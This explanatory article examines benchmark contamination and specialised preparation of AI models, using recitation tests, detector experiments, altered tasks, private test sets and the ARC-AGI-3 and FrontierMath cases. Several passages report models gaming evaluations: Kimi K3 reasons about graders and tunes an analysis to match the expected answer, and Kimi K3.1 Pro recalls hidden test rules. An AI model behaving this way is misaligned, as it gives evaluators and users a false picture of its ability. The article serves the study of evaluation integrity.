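After answering one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order with their solutions, and kept the misspelling "examble" from the original. In one OpenBookQA run, 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote completely matched the originals. Skill at programming or science can't explain this. The order also suggests that the model trained on a copy of the test file, rather than on scattered questions from web pages. These results don't show whether anyone at Baidu put the file there on purpose.

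The WinoGrande row is a false alarm. That benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. In one pair, for example, a surgeon gets the "easier" cases in one sentence and the "harder" cases in the other. A model that has one sentence in its prompt can write the other without having seen it before, which explains why all four models have similar figures.

The test can also miss leakage, because a model may have trained on an item but not recite it before the length limit. A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that the training data was clean. The strict rule misses some cases too. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but only 6.1% together with the matching solution.

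This method works much better on open base models than on commercial assistants, which normally stop after answering and whose settings the company controls. OpenAI worked around these limits in its study of SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question the models.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

The same researchers wanted to know how much each model's score depended on recited items. Their Anti-Hack score marks every recited item wrong and leaves the total number of items unchanged:

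Anti-Hack score = correct answers on items the model did not recite / all items

ERNIE's average score over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17% to 68.55%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo's average fell from 80.01% to 75.03%, DeepSeek's from 77.95% to 76.48%, and Hy3's from 79.86% to 78.55%. For DeepSeek and Hy3, more than a third of each model's drop came from WinoGrande, where the matches aren't evidence of leakage.

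An Anti-Hack score is a lower limit rather than an estimate of what the model would have scored without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.66% because it had recited 158 of the 164 problems, and only the other six could still count. The model solved all six, but six out of 164 is only 3.66%.

Dividing the remaining correct answers by the number of unrecited items gives a fairer comparison. For ERNIE, the published figures work out as follows:

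| Benchmark | Original score | Anti-Hack score | Score on unrecited items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | About 86% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% |

The clearest sign of an unfair advantage is on GPQA, where ERNIE correctly answered 76% of the questions it recited and only 50% of the others. The other three models scored 48–51% on the whole test, so the leak may have raised ERNIE's score by about nine points. It seems to have made little difference on HumanEval and OpenBookQA, perhaps because these tests are easy for current models. All these figures are uncertain, because the unrecited items could also have been in the training data and the recited items may differ in difficulty from the rest.

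This test would not detect lookalike data, because a recited florist problem matches no test item. The model's Anti-Hack score would equal its ordinary score, even if all of its improvement came from practicing on lookalikes. The test would also miss the bakery paraphrase, because the matching rule accepts only the original wording. DeepSeek's small loss is good evidence that its average doesn't depend on recited items, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek bought or generated similar ones.

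### Why reasoning models are hard to check

A model can show signs of having trained on a text even if it doesn't recite it. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, and they tend to give higher probabilities to the words of a text they trained on. Many detectors use this by comparing suspected test items with similar text that the model can't have seen. Researchers often test a detector on random pairs of one seen and one unseen item, and measure how often it gives the seen item the higher score. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a perfect detector would achieve 100%.

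In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves. They took half the questions from each of six mathematics and science benchmarks and had a stronger model write solutions. They then fine-tuned small open models on those solutions together with ordinary training data. A model from the Qwen family trained this way averaged 47.2% on the benchmarks, compared with 38.4% when trained on ordinary data alone.

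At this stage, detection worked fairly well. Three simple detectors averaged about 73%, and the best one about 89%, though it needs data like the model's training set, which an outsider usually lacks. The researchers then trained the model further by reinforcement learning on clean questions. Detection kept getting worse across the benchmarks as this training went on, up to the 156 steps they tried.

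The contaminated model kept its unfair advantage after reinforcement learning on clean questions, averaging 45.6% compared with 40.5% for a model with clean training throughout. But the probabilities it gave to its answers on seen and unseen questions had become more alike, which removed the difference that the detectors use to identify contamination.

Wang and colleagues found that a common part of reinforcement learning algorithms hides the contamination. This part compares the model's new word probabilities with its old ones and limits how far each update can change them. A simpler method, which only retrains the model on its own successful answers, did not hide the contamination. Adding the comparison and limit to that method made detection harder again. Developers use these limits to keep training stable, so ordinary training can hide contamination without anyone intending it.

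The researchers also tested contamination at the very end of training by fine-tuning finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked reasoning. Scores rose sharply, but almost all the contamination detectors did little better than guessing. The contaminated models had become more confident on both seen and unseen questions.

That result suggests why these detectors would also fail on lookalike data. A model that has practised ten thousand florist problems will probably be more confident on both the baker problem and any new problem with the same structure, so a detector that compares the two would find no gap in confidence. An outsider could instead compare the baker problem with a different kind of question, but then a gap might only mean that the model is better at one subject than another.

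These experiments used models of seven and eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The prediction that much longer reinforcement learning would defeat every detector is extrapolated from 156 steps. Still, there is little reason to expect outsiders to do better with closed models, because many companies don't reveal the word probabilities that the detectors need.

### Changing the task

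Another approach is to change a test item so that the memorised answer is wrong. For example, if the answer to a problem about a baker's rolls is 25, adding that the baker also gives away five rolls changes it to 20. A model that has learned arithmetic should solve the changed problem, but one that has memorised "25" will get it wrong.

MaxxBench, a set of tasks that Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, does this for programming. It starts from 89 tasks in DeepSWE, whose tasks people wrote from scratch, according to Epoch AI. The makers of MaxxBench changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase file names, and updated the solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a separate run of both versions:

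| Result | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original 89 tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Score on the changed 89 tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

The researchers suggest that these models may have overfitted to the familiar tasks, but the scores may also have dropped because the changed tasks are harder. An added requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and a change to the starting code can make a clean solution more difficult. DeepSeek's model lost about 18% of its original score and Kimi about 19%. Both would have dropped by roughly this much if the changes had added a difficulty that makes any good programmer fail about one time in five, and the results would look the same if both were equally overfitted. With 89 tasks, the 2.5-point difference between the two drops is too small to suggest that one model was more overfitted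 than the other.

Several checks could separate these explanations. Programmers who have seen neither version could attempt both, which would show whether the changed tasks take longer or cause more mistakes. Researchers could also test a model that finished training before DeepSWE came out on both versions. If its score fell by 15 points too, the changes would be the likely cause. Researchers could also read the failed solutions. If a model keeps using the original file names despite an instruction to use lowercase ones, that is much better evidence of memory than a lower score.

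A few striking failures prove little, because even very good models are inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy prompts grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of individual prompts correctly, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Independent errors could explain most of that gap, since a model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time would get all four right about 89% of the time. A model will therefore sometimes solve an original task and fail its variant by chance. MaxxBench reduces this problem by averaging over many tasks and repeated attempts.

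Changed tasks are also better at detecting leakage than at detecting training on lookalike data. A model trained on thousands of varied bug reports, each with its own rules about file names, may handle a changed rule very well. Its scores would then not drop on MaxxBench, even though its developer bought the practice tasks because they resembled DeepSWE. A drop would reveal lookalike training only if the practice tasks had all followed the same conventions, so that the model learned to apply them without checking.

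Testers can write an entirely new set of items to the same description instead of altering old ones. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. A model that scores much lower on the new problems than on the old ones has probably trained on the old ones, provided that the two sets are equally difficult, which is easier to achieve for school arithmetic than for software projects. But a good replica has the same format and subject as the original, so a model trained on ten thousand similar problems should do well on both. GSM1k could therefore reveal memorised answers, but not how much a model had practised for the format.

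### The pelican on a bicycle

A study of a much less serious benchmark shows one way to distinguish the effect of preparation from the effect of a test's difficulty. The programmer Simon Willison asks each major new language model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a text format for images. The results became so well known that people began to suspect developers of training models for the test.

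Castillo (2026) tested this in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* by comparing the famous prompt with similar ones. Combining eight animals with six vehicles gave 48 prompts, including a heron on a scooter and a whale in a boat. Seven models each drew every prompt three times, producing 1,008 images. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave each image separate scores from one to five for the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene.

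Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. These low rankings don't rule out that developers prepared their models for the test, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. A bicycle needs matching wheels, a connected frame, handlebars, a seat and pedals, and about two-thirds of the bicycle images had one of these parts missing or disconnected.

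Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical model that separates the influences on each rating. It estimated how good each company's model was overall, how difficult each of the 48 combinations was for all the models, and any extra advantage a particular company had with pelicans, with bicycles, or with the two together. A judge that favoured one company's style in general would not distort the result much, because the regression counts a general advantage separately.

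No company had a clear advantage with pelicans. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did 0.27 rating points better on bicycles than expected, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the study estimated 21 such effects, three for each of seven companies, so about one would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance. For the pelican and bicycle together, the largest effect, 0.35 points for GLM-5.2, was not statistically significant.

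The study is good evidence against a large, narrow effort by any one of these companies, but weaker evidence against a small one, because each model drew the famous scene only three times and the analysis could not distinguish an advantage of a third of a rating point from chance. The regression also compares each company with the average of the seven, so if all of them had prepared equally, it would attribute the shared improvement to the scene being easy to draw. The low raw ranking counts against a large shared effort, but nobody knows how badly the models would have drawn the scene without one.

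Lookalike data could also escape notice. If a company trained its model on thousands of drawings of animals in vehicles, the model would improve across the whole grid, including on the heron and the whale. This improvement would show up in the regression as general drawing skill. In a sense that would be correct, since the model would be better at drawing animals in vehicles.

### Clues in a model's reasoning

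A model's written reasoning can show what it knew before a test, while its score shows only whether it succeeded. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour numbering although its prompt didn't contain it, and quotes the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Both pairings match ARC's numbering.

A model guessing at random among ten colours would match two particular numbers correctly about once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly learned the pairings. The public puzzle files contain numbers rather than colour names. The names appear in software that displays the puzzles and in articles, code and worked solutions about them. Gemini could have learned the pairings from any of these, or from puzzles that somebody generated in the same format. Gemini didn't reveal an answer to a hidden puzzle, so we can't use this clue to distinguish leakage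 from lookalike data.

The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much more specific. Terminal-Bench checks a model's work with tests that the model can't see. One task in version 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't say how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests check this. Researchers wrote the opening of Kimi's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. The list included all four vocal ranges from the hidden tests.

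*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports how often this happened, repeating an experiment by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. An automatic judge counted the tasks on which a model stated a hidden rule that its instructions didn't contain:

| Situation | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the task normally | 1 of 63 tasks | 9 of 63 tasks |
| Listing its instructions | 6 of 66 tasks | 34 of 66 tasks |

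The normal attempts are more convincing because nothing in them encouraged the model to produce extra rules. If the two models were equally likely to state such rules, a gap of nine to one would arise by chance a little less than 2% of the time. Asking for a list probably leads to some guessing. K3's six cases indicate roughly how often guesses or the judge's mistakes might produce a match, and these can't easily account for 34 matches.

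For the normal attempts, the judge counted a rule only if it was also missing from everything the model's tools had returned up to that point. This excludes rules the model had innocently looked up. Terminal-Bench 3.0 allows internet access, although it keeps the tests in a separate container from the model's workspace.

Good guessing is a more plausible explanation in the music example, because harmony textbooks give typical ranges for each voice. In their original experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker edited tasks so that the files contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule. A model that had only guessed a sensible default should have followed the edited files instead. In their runs, K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 23.3% of attempts, and K3 never did.

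This points to leakage because ordinary lookalike data, such as other composition exercises, could teach a model which notes a soprano usually sings, but not which unstated limits one particular test enforces. The model could have learned those limits in at least two ways. The training data could have included the test files, or solutions written with knowledge of them. Or Moonshot could have used the tasks themselves for reinforcement learning, in which case the model might have learned the limits by trial and error from the rewards. Either would mean that test items had entered training, but wouldn't show that anyone intended to inflate the score.

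The comparison with K3 also narrows down when the model picked up the hidden rules. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the newer model as a post-trained version of K3, meaning that Moonshot trained the existing model further. Moonshot says this training involved much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model therefore probably picked up the rules during this later stage rather than from the original web text.

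It is unclear how much of the 65.7% that Moonshot reported on Terminal-Bench 4.0 came from recalled rules, because a model can state a hidden rule on a task it would have passed anyway. In one normal attempt at a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction that it had a physical reason to make, but rejected it by citing a ban that its instructions did not contain. This false memory may well have helped, since the submitted answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

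A model's reasoning can also show signs of practice that aren't tied to a particular test. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* examined how the older Kimi model, K3, worked through the company's biology benchmarks. K3 referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was constructed in about 61% of its attempts, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5, 10–14% for the GPT-5.6 models and none for Grok 4.5. To check whether the wording of the tasks had prompted this, LatchBio compared tasks that mentioned an evaluation with tasks that didn't. K3 showed the behaviour in 26% of attempts on the first set and 29% on the second.

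In one attempt, K3 tried several versions of an analysis to find one that reproduced the 20 genes listed in the question, and took a match as confirmation of what the grader would accept. One might expect this from a model trained heavily on automatically graded tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks those were or whether they resembled a public benchmark. The count comes from a keyword search, which can miss cases and include unrelated phrases such as "required fields". The habit didn't seem to help, since attempts with it tended to score lower.

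Kimi K3 often reasoned about graders but almost never stated Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro stated them on many tasks. A correct statement of an unpublished requirement has far fewer possible explanations than a general habit of looking for the grader, which could come from training on lookalike tasks or on many other kinds of graded work.

All these methods depend on seeing the model's reasoning, and some also require control over how that reasoning begins. Companies can hide the reasoning of closed models or show only a summary. A model may also use memorized material without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a lack of suspicious details is only weak evidence that the model wasn't specially prepared for the test.

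### Giving every model the same practice

Testers can make preparation matter less without having to detect it. They fine-tune every model on the same practice tasks for the benchmark, then run the test and rank the models by their new scores. Computer scientist Moritz Hardt developed this approach with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner.

Suppose model A scores 70% on school arithmetic and model B scores 60%. Testers then train both on the same ten thousand florist problems, after which A scores 74% and B scores 75%. B gained 15 points and A only 4, which suggests that A's lead came from earlier practice on this kind of problem. If A had stayed ten points ahead, the lead would more likely reflect a real difference in ability.

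Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this procedure to many open models on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models had scored higher than older ones trained with a similar amount of computing, but that advantage largely disappeared after equal practice. The older models had apparently scored lower more because they were unfamiliar with the tasks than because they lacked ability. In later work known as "train before test", Hardt and other colleagues extended the procedure to more benchmarks and found that the models' rankings were then much more consistent across benchmarks.

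Unlike recitation, this method deals with lookalike data directly. Every model gets a large supply of florist problems, so it doesn't matter whether a developer had already bought them, generated them or collected them by accident. Practice tends to have diminishing returns, so a model that has already trained on ten thousand such problems gains little from ten thousand more, and the others can catch up.

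This procedure works less well against leakage. Practice on florist problems won't give model B the memorised answer to the baker problem, so a model that trained on the test items can keep its lead. Contamination persisted in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which supports this concern, although they used reinforcement learning for the later training rather than this procedure. Testers would need to check for leaked items separately or use new ones.

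The ranking can also depend on the details of the practice. A small model may learn faster with one training setting and a large one with another, so giving both the same training can favor one of them. For long programming tasks, the testers would need working environments and graders as well as practice questions, and fine-tuning on worked solutions might make a finished reasoning model worse at tasks it could already do. Larger models also cost more to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, and most academic groups can't afford this sort of training on a model that large, even when the weights are public.

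Outsiders can't run the procedure on closed models on their own computers, because they don't have the weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune certain models through a paid service, but the company decides which models to offer and how the training works. Testers therefore couldn't confirm that two rivals' models had received the same preparation unless the developers ran the training under agreed rules or gave an independent group access to the weights.

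## Keeping the test private

Searching a finished model for signs of preparation works poorly, especially when the developer used lookalike data. Evaluators can instead withhold test items from the people who train the models. A held-out set makes it much harder to train on the test itself, but it helps less against lookalike data, because a developer may know what kind of items the test contains without seeing them.

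### What a developer can still learn

Some evaluators publish the questions and hide only the answers, but a developer can pay people to write an answer key and then train on it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics, is one of the hardest such tests, and Our World in Data says many of its problems might take a specialist hours or days. If 50 problems took three days each and specialists cost $1,000 a day, a complete answer key would cost $150,000. That is less than the lowest estimate given earlier for a set of 874 office tasks. Published questions also show anyone who wants to order similar ones exactly what to ask for.

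Evaluators who hide the questions as well still have to give them to the model. With a closed model, they send each question to the developer's API, the service through which outside programs use the model. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with exams for people, who can memorise only a little of what they see. An API request contains the whole question, and the developer could log it and later train on it. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator has no easy way to check what happens on the developer's servers.

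The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the model's answers also pass through the developer's servers. In a game benchmark, the data includes every screen and move, up to the screen that shows the model has won. So once a model wins a private game, its developer has handled a complete solution to it, even if no one kept a copy.

Evaluators can avoid this by running the model on their own machines. The US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after an evaluation ends. In the ARC Prize Foundation's competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, entrants submit a whole system that runs without internet access.

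This arrangement limits which models can take part. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an openly available model with 176 billion parameters. ARC-AGI-3 allows a single graphics card and nine hours, so Frieder had to remove some of the model's components and compress others to three bits per number. The leading closed models would not fit within these limits, and their developers guard the weights closely. To enter, those developers would have to trust the evaluator with their weights at least as much as evaluators now trust them with the test.

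People can leak items too. The foundation gives its most secret games to very few partners, and the people who write test items also know what is in them. A lawyer who writes ten private test items and later sells 50 training tasks to a developer may reuse the same ideas without copying anything.

### Picking the luckiest version

Even an evaluator who keeps every item private normally tells the developer the score. A developer that can get many models scored can then choose the one that does best on the hidden set. Suppose several versions of a model all have a true success rate of 70%. On a 100-item test, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so if the developer announces only the best score, it will probably be above 70%.

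| Versions scored | Expected best score on 100 items | Expected best score on 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 75% | 72% |
| 20 | 79% | 74% |
| 100 | 81% | 75% |

On new items, the chosen version's score would fall back to 70%. The table assumes that the versions make independent errors, but versions of one model usually fail on many of the same items, so the real effect is smaller.

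Kaggle limits this by giving entrants feedback on one set of items during a competition and deciding the final ranking on another. The precaution is sensible because people enter so often. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 entries in that year's two ARC competitions, about 12 per team. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard that entrants could see, while the winning score on the final ranking was 72.56%. Selection could explain this difference, but so could a slightly harder final set.

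### Should the private items resemble the public ones?

Suppose an arithmetic benchmark has 500 public problems and 100 private ones, all drawn at random from the same pool. If the public problems leak into a model's training data, the model will do better on them than on the private ones, and the evaluator will see a gap. If the developer instead trains the model on ten thousand new problems that resemble the benchmark's, both scores will rise together. The evaluator therefore can't tell from the lack of a gap whether the developer prepared the model for the test.

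The evaluator could make the private problems different, perhaps by asking about speeds and fences instead of bakeries and florists. Practice on florist problems would help less with these, so a prepared model would score lower on the private set than on the public one. But an unprepared model might also score lower, because problems about speeds may be harder. The evaluator therefore has to choose between a private set too similar to the public one to reveal lookalike training and one whose results are hard to interpret.

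Chance makes the interpretation harder still. Suppose a model scores 80% on the 500 public problems and 70% on the 100 private ones, and the two sets are equally difficult. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The observed gap of ten points is barely two standard errors, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to almost 20 points. An evaluator who tested 20 unprepared models in this way would expect about one gap of this size by luck alone.

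Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the smaller, private set. Expanding the public set to 5,000 problems would reduce the standard error only to 4.6 points, whereas expanding the private set to 500 would reduce it to 2.7. Private sets tend to be small because their items are expensive to commission, check and keep secret.

To separate preparation from difficulty, the evaluator needs results from someone who can't have prepared. If P is the public score and H the held-out score, the useful quantity is

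excess gap = (P − H for the model) − (P − H for the control)

As with MaxxBench's changed tasks, the control could be people new to the test or a model that finished training before the benchmark came out. Suppose such a model scores 60% on the public problems and 52% on the private ones. Eight points of the ten-point gap would then seem to come from the private problems being harder, leaving an excess of two. The correction also adds noise. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the excess would be about 7.3 points, though it should be lower because both models attempted the same problems.

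People are an imperfect control because they find different things hard than models do. The gap between their scores on the two sets may therefore be a poor guide to a model's expected gap. An older model is a closer match, but it may be too weak to solve many of the items in either set.

### How ARC-AGI-3 divides its games

The ARC Prize Foundation chose private games for ARC-AGI-3 that are unlike the public ones. The benchmark has 135 games in three sets, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. The 25 public games demonstrate the format. The foundation uses another 55 games, which are semi-private, to test models through developers' APIs, and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for the competition. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four private or semi-private games for every public one.

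The private games are harder for both people and models, and they use a broader set of mechanics that overlaps little with the public set. A developer who generates a million variations on the 25 public games will therefore train a model on many things that the private games don't require. The foundation also withholds the games' informal names and publishes only four-character codes, because a name might reveal a game's goal.

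The foundation also checks that new games differ from earlier ones. It counts two games as too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. Suppose each game takes a 400-line program to solve. The pair fails only if one program of 400 lines or fewer solves both, which means the second game requires no extra code. If the solutions share 300 lines, a joint program needs about 500, and the games pass. The check therefore catches near duplicates, but games that pass may still have a lot in common, and practice on one could help with the other. The foundation cannot compare its games with those that developers have generated in private.

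The scoring method partly controls for difficulty, because a long game also raises the human baseline. But each level's baseline includes only the people who finished that level. A game qualifies for the benchmark if two of ten testers complete it, and the eight who gave up don't affect the baseline for the last level. A harder game can therefore lower a model's score by more than the baseline corrects for.

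The foundation says it will never list public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because those games are easier and designers can study them. The replay program described earlier gets a perfect score on them. This policy stops developers from advertising a meaningless score. It also means that readers can't use the leaderboard to compare public and private scores, though the comparison would reveal little here. The private games are deliberately harder, and for a model that scores about 50%, the standard error of the difference between scores on 25 games and 55 could be as high as 12 points.

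Some evidence suggests that the unfamiliar design initially worked. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from two models that scored below 0.5% on the semi-private games in May 2026. The models kept mistaking public games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban, and wasted moves on the wrong rules. Practice on thousands of games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3 would probably mislead a model much less than knowledge of these other games did.

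### Could anyone enforce "not specially prepared"?

The foundation wants its official leaderboard to report systems that have "not been specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3". It compares such systems to a person who walks into a testing centre without having heard of the benchmark. In the paper, it promises to discount gains from direct targeting, with the necessary qualification "to the extent possible".

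The foundation planned to send every model the same short prompt, supply no tools, and leave purpose-built harnesses to a community leaderboard with self-reported scores. But the paper acknowledges that a model may use its own tools behind the API. A developer could put a library of strategies for grid games there, and the foundation would see only the model's moves.

Keeping the test private gives the benchmark's makers no control over training. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 small puzzle games. It may have generated them after reading the ARC-AGI-3 paper, bought them from a company that had read it, or made them to teach a model to explore unfamiliar software sensibly. All three cases could produce the same model, but only the third clearly complies with the rule against benchmark-specific training. A developer could also break the rule by accident, since recordings of the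 public games are online and web crawlers may collect them.

A rule about actions would be easier to enforce than one about purpose. The foundation could ask each developer to declare in writing whether it trained on the public games or recordings of them, whether it bought or generated interactive grid games, and whether it used ARC-AGI-3 scores to choose training data. An independent auditor could then inspect samples of the training data and apply the foundation's program-length check to training games and private games, without showing either side's games to the other. A developer could still lie or refuse, but the leaderboard could note any refusal.

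Such a declaration would have helped in the case of Claude Opus 5. On 24 July 2026 the model scored 30.2%, the highest result at the time according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Anthropic could therefore have paid people to label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles. There is no evidence that it did, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain.

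The Decoder also compares the result with Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Preparation for ARC-AGI-3 would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the two benchmarks reward somewhat different skills or if Witness is too small to separate the models.

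### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok 4.20 with 0.10%. According to ARC Prize's results table, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on 9 July, Opus 5 scored 30.16% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%.

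The table gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. ARC Prize's own report on GPT-6 Astra and Faisal's article give lower scores for some of the same models on the foundation's Standard harness:

| Model | Official results table | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 97.72% | 81.2% |
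| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 100% | 70.3% |

The higher figures for the GPT and Gemini models come from the reasoning-preserving harness described earlier. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for testing its models with their reasoning preserved in this way. The choice of harness also changes the ranking. On the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points, but with only 55 games, the standard error of that lead could be as high as eight points.

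Leaked games might explain the rise. If the foundation has kept the same semi-private set throughout, OpenAI's servers have received those games for at least six versions of its models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2. By September they had also handled winning moves for nearly all of the games. OpenAI therefore had many opportunities to collect this data, but that isn't evidence that it kept or used any of it.

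The competition provides some evidence that systems can score high on unseen private games without leaked items. Its winner scored 72.56% on the fully private games, which don't pass through developers' APIs, with a system that ran offline on modest hardware. But entrants design their systems for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder's agents, for example, test ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and save the confirmed rules in files. The winning score therefore doesn't measure how well a system would do without special preparation.

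The foundation could test for a leak by also running a leading model on the fully private games. If the model scored 99% on the semi-private set and 90% on an equally difficult new set, the difference would be about two standard errors. But the test would send the fully private games to the developer's servers, so the foundation could run a clean check only once per developer unless the developer handed over its model.

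Comparing models across ARC's own benchmarks leaves the same ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Sonnet scores 83.9% and Inkling 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they score 72.44% and 2.55%. Inkling may have practised the older puzzles and never learned to explore. Sonnet may have practised on games, or it may just be much better at acting over many steps. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 measure something that the older puzzles miss, but the scores don't show how each model acquired it.

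### Do private benchmarks last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when its scores can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. Overall, 29 were highly or very highly saturated. Many people expect private tests to resist saturation for longer because nobody can train on them directly, but these results don't support that.

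The evidence that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones is thin. The sample contained 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also measured how saturated each benchmark was at one point in time, not how quickly it got there. The two groups were of similar age, so their saturation levels give a rough idea of their relative speed.

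The measure itself depends heavily on a technical choice. Akhtar and colleagues take the lead of the best model over the fifth-best, Δ, and calculate

saturation index = exp(−(Δ / SE)²)

where SE is the standard error of the lead. An index near 1 means that the leading models are practically tied. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they calculate the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 500-item test and the fifth-best 85%. With this adjustment the index is 0.77, which they class as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error it is 0.003, which they class as very low.

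They checked alternatives and found that the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks kept the same class under the ordinary formula. The formula also partly explains one of the main findings, that larger tests are less saturated, because a larger test has a smaller standard error, which lowers the index for any given lead. The finding that expert-curated benchmarks hold up better doesn't have this problem, but it is also uncertain because the groups differ in age.

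Even a reliable saturation index would not measure contamination. Leading models may tie because they can all do the task, because the test is too small to separate them, or because faulty items cap their scores, as in SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation a neutral phenomenon. Their index depends only on the distance between the leading models' scores, so it can be high even when those models all score about 20%.

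Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. If four models score 80% and a fifth scores 98% because it has memorised the answers, the lead grows and the saturation index falls, even though the top score cannot be trusted.

The study lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. In ARC Prize's later results table, ten entries from three companies have exactly the same ARC-AGI-1 score, 98.5%. The index for that group is 1, its maximum, even though official scores come from private puzzles. The companies may all have trained on large numbers of similar puzzles, as ARC Prize suspects, or their models may have become good enough to solve almost any puzzle of this difficulty, and the tie is equally consistent with both explanations.

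### Who holds the answers to FrontierMath

Private benchmarks also require readers to trust whoever holds the unpublished problems. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a very difficult test with almost all of its problems unpublished. Only 12 are public, according to Our World in Data. Readers could reasonably have assumed that no AI company had the rest.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for 300 problems, owned them, and had both the problems and the solutions, apart from a planned hold-out of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Its contract also barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI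 announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

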